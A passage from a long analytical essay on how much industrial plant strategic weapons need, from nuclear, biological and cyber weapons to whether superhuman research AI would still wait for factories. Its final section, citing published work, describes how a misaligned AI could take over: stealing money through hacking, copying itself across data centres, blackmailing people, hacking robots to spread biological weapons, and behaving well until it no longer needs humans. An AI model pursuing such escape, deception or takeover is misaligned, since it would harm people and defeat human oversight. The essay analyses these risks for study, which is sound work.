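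The new design then multiplied the explosive power that those plants' output could provide. By Schwartz's figures, the American arsenal of 1960 had the explosive power of 1,366,000 Hiroshima bombs. It contained about 20,000 weapons, so the average one was more than 60 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Every country known to have tested a hydrogen bomb had tested a fission bomb first. China took 32 months to get from one to the other, and France took eight and a half years. France had reactors and plutonium, but its physicists did not find the key idea for a hydrogen bomb design until 1967. Its enrichment plant was also late, which contributed to the delay. Still, the comparison suggests that design ideas can determine the order in which countries that already have plants for making fissile material get the hydrogen bomb. The same idea would not have helped Germany in 1942, because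 it had no fission bomb and no way of making one.

### What it costs to deliver a bomb

A warhead also needs something to carry it. The table shows how *Atomic Audit* divides American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996. The figures are in billions of 1996 dollars, as given in NTI's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*.

| Purpose | Cost | Share |
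|---|---|---|
| Developing, testing and building warheads | 409 | 7.0% |
| Deploying the forces to deliver them | 3,241 | 55.7% |
| Targeting and control | 831 | 14.3% |
| Defence against nuclear attack | 937 | 16.1% |
| Waste and environmental clean-up | 365 | 6.3% |
| Dismantling | 31 | 0.5% |
| **Total, including small items** | **5,821** | **100%** |

The forces that carried the warheads cost eight times as much as the warheads. In Brookings' *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, Schwartz calls the explosives "relatively inexpensive given the scale of the program". The Manhattan Project accounts for about 5% of warhead spending and less than half a percent of the total.

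Once the plants were running, warheads became cheap. The United States made more than 70,000 of them at an average of just under $6 million each, compared with an average of $5 billion for the first four bombs, according to Brookings. A B-52H bomber cost $42.9 million to develop and buy, excluding crews, fuel and bases, according to Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost*.

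The figure for delivery forces is partly guesswork. Many aircraft, ships and guns could use either nuclear or ordinary weapons, and the military kept no separate accounts for the two roles. Schwartz assigned 15% of the cost of these forces, or $1.2 trillion, to nuclear weapons. If the figure for delivery forces includes all of that, leaving it out would reduce their share to 44% and raise the warheads' share to 9%. Delivery would still cost five times as much as the warheads. Schwartz thinks 15% may well be too low, and a higher percentage would widen the gap.

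A country could also deter an enemy with far fewer warheads. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, estimated that 720 warheads on 45 submarines would be enough. The United States already had six times that many warheads. Schwartz attributes much of the excess to rivalry between the armed services, fear of the Soviet Union and the way the budget worked. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the warheads, so the services treated them as free and had little reason to ask for fewer.

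These figures therefore show what the United States chose to spend rather than what a deterrent must cost. But even Burke's modest plan called for 45 ballistic missile submarines, which only a country with advanced heavy industry could build. Delivery was a much smaller obstacle in 1945, because the Army had already paid for the B-29 for other reasons.

### Biological weapons

The largest known biological weapons programme was enormous, even though such weapons need no rare metal and a contagious disease can spread without a fleet of bombers. The Soviet Union ran the programme in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), estimate that it employed as many as 65,000 people at its height, about half the Manhattan Project's peak. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the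 United States in 1992, put its annual budget near the end at around $1 billion. That is roughly a tenth of what the Manhattan Project spent in 1944, allowing for inflation, though converting Soviet budgets into dollars is largely guesswork.

Small groups have done badly with biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific degrees. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and none is known to have killed anyone. The cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but with a chemical weapon. Another cult's biological attack in Oregon in 1984 made 751 people ill but killed no one.

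The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Khan's centrifuge plans left out the same kind of tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside someone who has it. Even the Soviet programme struggled to move work from one site to another and had to send experienced people along with the documents. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), also stress the difference between reading about a technique and being able to carry it out.

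An attack that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fits this argument. The FBI concluded that the attacker was a scientist with long experience in an Army laboratory. If so, one person could do what a rich cult could not, having already learned the work at the government's expense. But the suspect died before trial, and some scientists doubted the evidence.

The need for skill is a weaker barrier than a shortage of fissile material, because a patient organisation can acquire skill without building a plant that a satellite could photograph. The Soviet programme had 65,000 people, but it was preparing for a world war and duplicated work at many sites, so its size does not prove that every biological weapon needs that many.

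Such weapons would also be of doubtful strategic use. The Soviet Union could not openly threaten anyone with a weapon it denied having, so the programme did little to deter its enemies. A contagious disease might also spread back to the country that released it. This risk would matter less to a group that did not care who died, which makes biological weapons more worrying as a means of mass killing than as a way to win a war.

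### Cyberattack

Computer code needs even less industry. Copying it costs almost nothing, and it can reach its target over a network. Recent AI systems have also reduced the skilled labour an attack requires.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear.

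By the autumn, attackers were making wide use of AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access to better ones. The agency said their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

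AI has therefore made cyberattacks more common, but more ordinary break-ins do not amount to a strategic weapon. No cyberattack so far has clearly decided a war or forced a major power to give way. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine around the world and did $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate, but it did not change the course of the war in Ukraine.

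Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, came closest to being a strategic weapon that didn't need heavy industry. It probably broke about 1,000 of the 9,000 or so centrifuges there, and Iran replaced them. By May 2025 Iran was running twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. The United States and Israel, which are widely believed to have written the virus, bombed Iran's enrichment plants the following month.

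Stuxnet also needed some heavy equipment. According to the New York Times, its makers tested it on real centrifuges of the type Iran used. Without such tests, they could not be sure that it would damage Iran's machines, which they had never seen. Few hacking groups could have bought or built a copy of part of an enrichment plant.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a more general reason for the modest results. An attacker wants speed, powerful effects and control, but improving one usually makes the others worse. Damaging a power grid badly, for example, takes long preparation, and a fast-spreading virus such as NotPetya can hit the wrong victims. AI could ease this problem by doing the preparation much faster. Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian attacks on Ukraine before such AI systems existed, so it may not be a good guide to what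 they will make possible.

The historical record is also weak evidence because no major power has yet used everything it has against another in a full-scale war, and governments may be keeping their best attacks for one. But an attack that depends on a secret flaw makes a poor deterrent, because revealing the flaw lets the enemy repair it.

### What makes a weapon depend on industry?

Weapons depend most on heavy industry when they need a rare material. The Manhattan Project had to build its plants before it could make one bomb, and countries developed the hydrogen bomb quickly only if they already had such plants. Better methods can shrink the plants, as the centrifuge did, but a plant must still run long enough to make enough material for a bomb.

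Bulk is a looser constraint. The B-29 and the proximity fuze needed huge factories to affect the whole war, but not to produce the first aircraft or the first shell. A good idea can therefore be useful while the factories are still growing. It can also reduce the bulk required. Proximity fuzes, for example, let gunners bring down each aircraft with far fewer shells.

The cost of delivering a weapon depends on what a country already owns. The Manhattan Project could use an existing bomber, whereas the V-2's makers had to develop a rocket, which carried only a ton. A weapon that can travel over the internet avoids most of this cost, though its makers still have to find a way into the target.

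Testing is the hardest of the four to avoid. The United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests by September 1992, and the makers of the proximity fuze kept firing samples from each day's production long after the design worked. Aum Shinrikyo did not find out that its biological weapons didn't work until it used them, and the makers of Stuxnet needed real centrifuges to test it on. Better theory or simulation can reduce the number of tests, but a government that plans to rely on a new weapon in war will want to see it work.

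Biological and cyber weapons need neither fissile material nor fleets of bombers, so a breakthrough in either could become dangerous much sooner than one in nuclear physics. Neither has yet matched the strategic effect of the atomic bomb. Radar is a better example of an invention that had strategic effect without a Manhattan Project. A few dozen British radar stations helped prevent an invasion in 1940, but only because Britain already had an electronics industry to equip them and factories building the fighters they guided.

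## Would AI that does research better than people still have to wait for factories?

Radar helped Britain in 1940 because British factories were ready to make it. AI that did research better than people might invent things much faster than British physicists did, but somebody would still have to build them. The argument that such an AI would have to wait for factories has three premises:

1. A weapon that can decide a war or deter a major power needs physical plant, whether to make a rare material, to make equipment in large numbers or to deliver the weapon.
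2. That plant takes years and a great many workers to build.
3. Better thinking does not remove the need for plant, and does little to shorten the time it takes to build.

If all three are true, the owners of an AI that could do ten years of physics in a week would still have to wait years. Research made up only 9% of the Manhattan Project's cost, which seems to support this.

The best-known advocates of a view like this are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton University. In AI as Normal Technology, a 2025 essay that they have been expanding into a book, they argue that AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies first have to turn a new capability into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove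 them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

Their argument is mainly about the economy, and they do not extend all of it to weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they write that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which they call "a physical bottleneck that is genuinely hard to get around", and they see no equivalent for AI.

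Other experts disagree about whether AI will produce decisive weapons at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes one camp that expects the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to overpower everyone else cheaply. Another camp expects AI to take over much of people's work without giving anyone a decisive weapon. The argument that new weapons still need factories is a reason to hold the second view, although many people hold it because they expect AI to improve slowly.

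AI has already made discoveries with no equipment other than its computers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) notes that AI systems have begun to find original proofs for long-open mathematical problems. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

These results leave the question about weapons open, because mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, while Los Alamos had to explode a bomb's worth of plutonium to confirm that implosion worked.

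### Finding a cheaper route

AI might discover a way to make a weapon with a much smaller plant, as people have done before. A later centrifuge plant cost perhaps a twentieth as much to build as K-25 for the same output. If Kemp is right that the wartime centrifuge needed only three fairly simple changes, an AI that was good at mechanical engineering might have found them in 1942.

AI could also try many more ideas at once. The Manhattan Project usually gave each method to one laboratory, partly because it had only 6,000 to 10,000 scientists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That would be like having a million researchers, enough to give every method several rival teams.

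Some knowledge comes only from building things. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to transform industry very quickly. But in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, they accept that some technologies may not advance faster until industry has begun to grow, because researchers need physical infrastructure for their experiments. The Manhattan Project had several problems of this kind. A better physicist might have guessed that some product of fission would absorb neutrons in the Hanford reactors, but could not have known how strongly without measuring it. Nobody could measure the impurity in reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced some.

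But experiments need much smaller plants than production does. Clinton Laboratories, which supplied the plutonium for those measurements, cost 1.4% of the project's total, and its reactor in Tennessee started up nine months after construction began. An AI that needed a few pilot plants would wait months for each, but its owners could avoid building full-size factories they didn't need. Knowing in advance that plutonium would work would have saved the project seven times as much money as getting its research for free.

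So the claim that better thinking makes little difference to how much industrial plant a weapon needs is too strong, but an AI can only find a cheap route if one exists. The centrifuge made enrichment much cheaper, but every bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium. Nobody knows whether a strategic weapon that people have not yet thought of would need a plant on the scale of K-25 or only a workshop.

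### Using industry that already exists

The Army owned no uranium plants in 1942. It had the bomb three years later because it could call on companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide, which already had engineers, managers and suppliers. It also borrowed silver and electricians. An AI working for a government could use industry in the same way, and one working for a rich company could order what it needed.

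Existing industry could not supply everything, however. DuPont knew how to build chemical plants, but no company had ever built a plutonium plant. Even with the government's full support, Oak Ridge took 29 months from the start of construction to ship enough uranium for one bomb. AI might have shortened the design work, but people would still have had to make the pumps and magnets and put up the buildings.

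A recent economic model also suggests that reusing old factories saves little time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles, Binder calculated how quickly the American economy could expand if robots did all the work, then added the option of dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse. The country has about $50 trillion of such assets. In the model, reusing them made energy output double at most a few months sooner, because most are either in use or, like houses, of little help in building factories.

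Doubling the energy supply is a far bigger job than making a new weapon, though. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. A programme taking the same share of GDP today would spend around $125 billion a year and need only a small part of the country's machine shops and construction companies. Existing factories might start producing the weapon within months if it resembled something they already make, such as a drone. If it needed an entirely new process, as the atomic bomb did, two or three years seems a more reasonable guess.

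### Choosing weapons that need little industry

An AI, or the people using it, could also avoid waiting for factories by choosing a weapon that needs few of them, such as a biological or cyber weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might upset the balance between major powers. It might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or generate deceptions so convincing that enemy commanders could not tell what was happening. A sufficiently powerful cyberattack might suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

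To be decisive, any of these would have to overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists this as one of two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The other is that the advantage must arrive very suddenly. If it grows gradually, rivals can develop their own AI or intervene before it is too late.

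Destroying an enemy's power grid would not meet the condition about nuclear weapons, because submarines at sea could still retaliate. AI might find the submarines by analysing data that navies already collect. But if existing sensors do not detect them, somebody has to build better ones and spread them across the oceans. Missile defence needs even more hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to bring overwhelming military power, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In his account, which Amadori and colleagues quote, this depends on an industrial explosion happening first.

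Testing would be difficult too. A government that wanted to disarm a nuclear power would have to be almost certain of finding every submarine, and it could hardly rehearse the attack. It might have a working method for years without daring to rely on it.

Biological weapons also require some physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker still has to get materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each harder to obtain. But someone who only wants to kill a great many people, and does not mind retaliation, needs much less industry than a government that wants to win a war, so the need for factories gives little protection against such a person.

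### Building industry quickly

AI might also build the factories itself. The supply of workers has always limited how fast industry can grow, because factories need workers to run them. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, each new factory could help build the next ones. Davidson and Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion and expect it to go through three stages.

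In the first stage, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that this guidance could double what each worker produces, that better-run companies could triple output, and that office workers who had lost their jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these would increase output twelvefold, which they round down to tenfold.

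A tenfold increase looks optimistic. The estimate for companies compares the best with the average, and some of the best probably do well because they have better machines, which advice cannot provide. Good advice would not have solved Hanford's labour problem either, since most of the builders who resigned were ill, moving away or taking another job.

Robots take over the physical work in the second stage. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. One method starts with American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, clearly by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, in about two years factories could produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Working day and night under better management might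 cut this to a year or less.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and a population of fruit flies can double in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think the shortest possible doubling time for machines may also be days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison. Fruit flies show that something complicated can copy itself quickly, but they produce only more fruit flies and don't show how to design a tiny machine that could also build a steelworks.

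#### Binder's calculation

The robot stage is the easiest to test against real data, and Binder has done so in the most detail. His calculation assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do at a competitive cost, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that robots under its control can do the physical work. It also assumes that there are no new inventions and that everything else stays as it was in 2017, the year of the latest detailed figures.

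The figures come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Together, the tables show, for example, how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to expand a car factory.

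Binder then asks how fast such an economy could grow if it used everything it made to expand. In a simple form, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what every industry produces in a year. Some of that output goes into making other goods (Ax), some replaces worn-out equipment (Dx), and the rest becomes new plant (gBx). A, D and B come from the tables, and g is the rate of growth. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had championed implosion, showed how to find the mix of industries that gives the highest g.

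With a single industry the idea is easy to see. If factories worth $100 million can make $61 million of new factories a year, after replacing whatever wears out, then g is 0.61. At that rate output doubles in about 1.1 years:

ln 2 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.1

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the same answer for the whole American economy with free labour and today's working hours. The series uses 398 industries rather than 402. Binder then adds the obstacles one at a time. Each row of the table gives the doubling time in months with that obstacle and all those above it.

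| What the estimate includes | Today's working hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 |
| Some output going to consumers | 36 | 26 |

The cost of robots makes little difference to the result because it is small compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000. It would earn that back in six weeks if it worked nonstop in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years at today's working hours.

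Energy could be a bigger problem. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times over, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the solar estimate included only four hours of battery storage, far too little for a reliable supply. More batteries would lengthen the doubling time further, though probably not from one year to ten.

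#### The first doubling takes longer

These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Today's economy mostly makes things for consumers, so the change would take time.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy output to measure the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and the supply is slow to expand. Energy output could not double within the first two years. Allowing for construction delays and for people who want to go on consuming, Binder estimates that the first doubling would most likely take four to five years. The next would take about half as long.

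The series also has a simpler model, in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If s is that share, g the growth rate, and k the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after this many years:

t = ln(1 + gk/s) ÷ g

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, investing 13% of GDP doubles the economy in about four and a half years. Investing 0.4%, the Manhattan Project's share in 1944, doubles it in about ten. Starting with about a thirtieth of the investment therefore delays the doubling by about five and a half years, which is less than one might expect.

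The Manhattan Project was faster than any of this. It went from almost nothing to its peak of 125,310 workers in 22 months, and tested a bomb a year later. It could move that fast because it needed only a small share of an existing economy. A government that wanted one weapon of similar difficulty would have no reason to wait for the economy to double.

Such a government would not need many robots either, and for a project the size of the Manhattan Project, their skill would matter much more than their number. If the project's workers averaged 50 hours a week, about 37,000 robots working day and night could have matched their hours at the peak. At $30,000 each, the robots would cost $1.1 billion, a small fraction of the project's cost in today's money. By 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, according to Forethought, and none of those could build a reactor.

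Skilled robots might have saved the project a lot of construction time. Hanford's first large reactor took 21 months from order to start-up. Binder mentions that Tesla built a car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. If DuPont had matched that speed, and the reactors had then taken as long as they actually did to make enough plutonium for a bomb, Los Alamos would have had it early in 1944 instead of at the end of May 1945. This is a best case, because a reactor of an untried design is harder to build than a car factory. The plutonium would also have sat unused for more than a year until implosion was ready, unless AI had sped up that research as well.

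#### How far to trust the estimate

Binder is impatient with critics who do not engage with the production data. He compares them with Admiral William Leahy, who claimed expertise in explosives when he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was wrong because he did not know the physics. The MAUD Committee knew the physics but still underestimated the cost of the uranium plants by a factor of about 40. Understanding why the bomb was possible did not help the committee much in predicting how hard the plants would be to build.

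Binder's estimate is safer than the committee's in one respect, because it uses records of real steelworks and power stations, whereas the committee was pricing a kind of plant that nobody had built. But the robots are unproven, as the diffusion plant was. Even if they cost 40 times as much as expected, the economy would still grow much faster than it does now, but there would be no industrial explosion if they could not do the work.

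Much therefore depends on whether robots could do everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that growth can speed up tenfold or more only with full automation. If some mental tasks still need people, those tasks hold back everything else. Binder replies that people whose other work had gone could move into the remaining jobs. If people had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before they ran out. This answer works well for simple jobs but less well for those that need scarce skills. In the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos was short of physicists, and none of the tens of thousands of builders about to leave the project could have filled the gap.

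Fast growth might not also bring military dominance. Binder calculates that if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth a 30-year lead in technology. The early Cold War doesn't fit that estimate well, because the American economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet one, yet the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the Americans did.

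Growth over several years would also give rivals time to react. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a country that could see itself falling behind would copy the technology or interfere before the gap grew too large to close. A nuclear power could threaten to use its weapons while they could still reach their targets. An industrial explosion might eventually produce enough interceptors to make that threat empty, but the leading country would be vulnerable until then.

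### AI's own factories

AI is itself a product of heavy industry, on a larger scale than the bomb was, though people who argue that it would have to wait for factories tend to treat it as pure thought. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to October 2025, including $51.2 billion from data centres. Those data-centre sales alone were more than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

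At that rate Nvidia's data-centre customers were spending about $205 billion a year, or about 0.7% of American GDP, compared with the Manhattan Project's 0.4% in 1944. Because Nvidia sells to the whole world, it is fairer to compare its sales with world output. They were a little under 0.2% of that, which is a little under half the share of American GDP that went into the bomb. Nvidia's sales have grown since then, so the shares for 2026 are higher.

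The full cost is higher because a data centre also needs a building, cooling and power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* prices a server with eight AI chips at $275,000, or $425,000 including its share of the rest of the data centre.

AI companies divide their money much as the Manhattan Project did, but their industrial and scientific costs are harder to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on computing, far more than on researchers or data, though they give no exact split. The Manhattan Project's accounts could list K-25, which enriched uranium, separately from Los Alamos, which did research. An AI company can use the same computers to run experiments one day and serve customers the next, so its spending on computing is partly a scientific cost and partly an industrial one.

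The servers Binder describes each need about 12 kilowatts, so the power lines that served wartime Oak Ridge could run about 26,000 of them. Binder uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one server could replace over a hundred office workers. All 26,000 could then do the work of more than three million people. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and computing power alone does not make an AI good at physics. But even a hundredth of three million is several times the number of scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project.

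Before an AI can do research better than people, factories have to make its chips and someone has to build its data centres. Those data centres cannot enrich uranium or assemble missiles, so a weapon that needs its own plant would mean a further wait while that plant was built.

### Could a rival destroy the data centres?

Large plants are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang think this will stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. They object to a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a remote desert compound because satellites could easily observe it and an enemy could attack it before it succeeded.

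"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals will sabotage any AI project that threatens them, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would probably start by spying, and might then secretly corrupt the AI's training, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, or, in an extreme case, bomb it. Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and would push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could hide such a project, because it would use so much energy and so many chips and researchers. Concentrating it in one place for security would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

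*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments would behave like this. They may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage in time, and most past sabotage happened in wartime. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be a dramatic escalation between two nuclear powers. A leader might well hesitate to risk a war over software whose abilities nobody could be sure of.

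A satellite picture also shows only the building, and a data centre training a dangerous AI looks much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and want governments to allow inspections, but inspections would make the standoff depend on cooperation as well as threats. Destroying the building might not destroy the AI if its owners had kept a copy somewhere else.

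AI may not always need such large data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that one technical breakthrough could make AI much cheaper to train, and that controls which depend on a single bottleneck would then fail. Something like this happened to uranium enrichment when centrifuges replaced plants the size of K-25. AI that is good at research might well make such a breakthrough itself, since it can work on making AI more efficient without building anything new. The threat of attack on data centres is therefore most credible while AI still needs huge ones, and it would weaken just as AI became more capable.

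### If the AI acts against human wishes

In the cases discussed so far, somebody wants the AI to build the weapon. An AI acting against people's wishes would be in a much weaker position than Groves, who had the government's authority. It would have to get its factories by theft, deception or persuasion.

Money might be the easiest part. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and they think an AI could copy its methods. It could also put copies of itself in many data centres and blackmail people who got in its way. With money, it could order parts from ordinary companies, whose staff would not need to know who the customer was or what the parts were for. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

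But secrecy would be much harder without a government's help. American and British intelligence agencies followed the trade in centrifuge parts for years, and that trade was small compared with building a plant like K-25. An AI in hiding would do better to avoid anything that needed a large plant. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then slowly rebuilds industry once people can no longer resist.

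Rebuilding is the weak point in that scenario. The AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, nearly all of them run by people. If it crippled humanity too soon, its electricity would fail and its chips would eventually wear out with nobody to replace them. Tens of thousands of robots might keep a few data centres running for a while, but making new chips requires a long chain of specialised factories. Until robots can run those factories, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

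An industrial explosion would remove that reason. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure, and that faster industrial growth would make this possible sooner. The AI could behave well while governments and companies competed to build robot factories, and try to take control only when it no longer needed people to run them.

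An AI might gain control of industry without a decisive moment. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies hand AI one decision after another because competitors that use it are faster. Each step would be legal and would probably save money. An AI that gained control this way would still have waited for factories, as the argument from plants predicts, but people would have built them for it.
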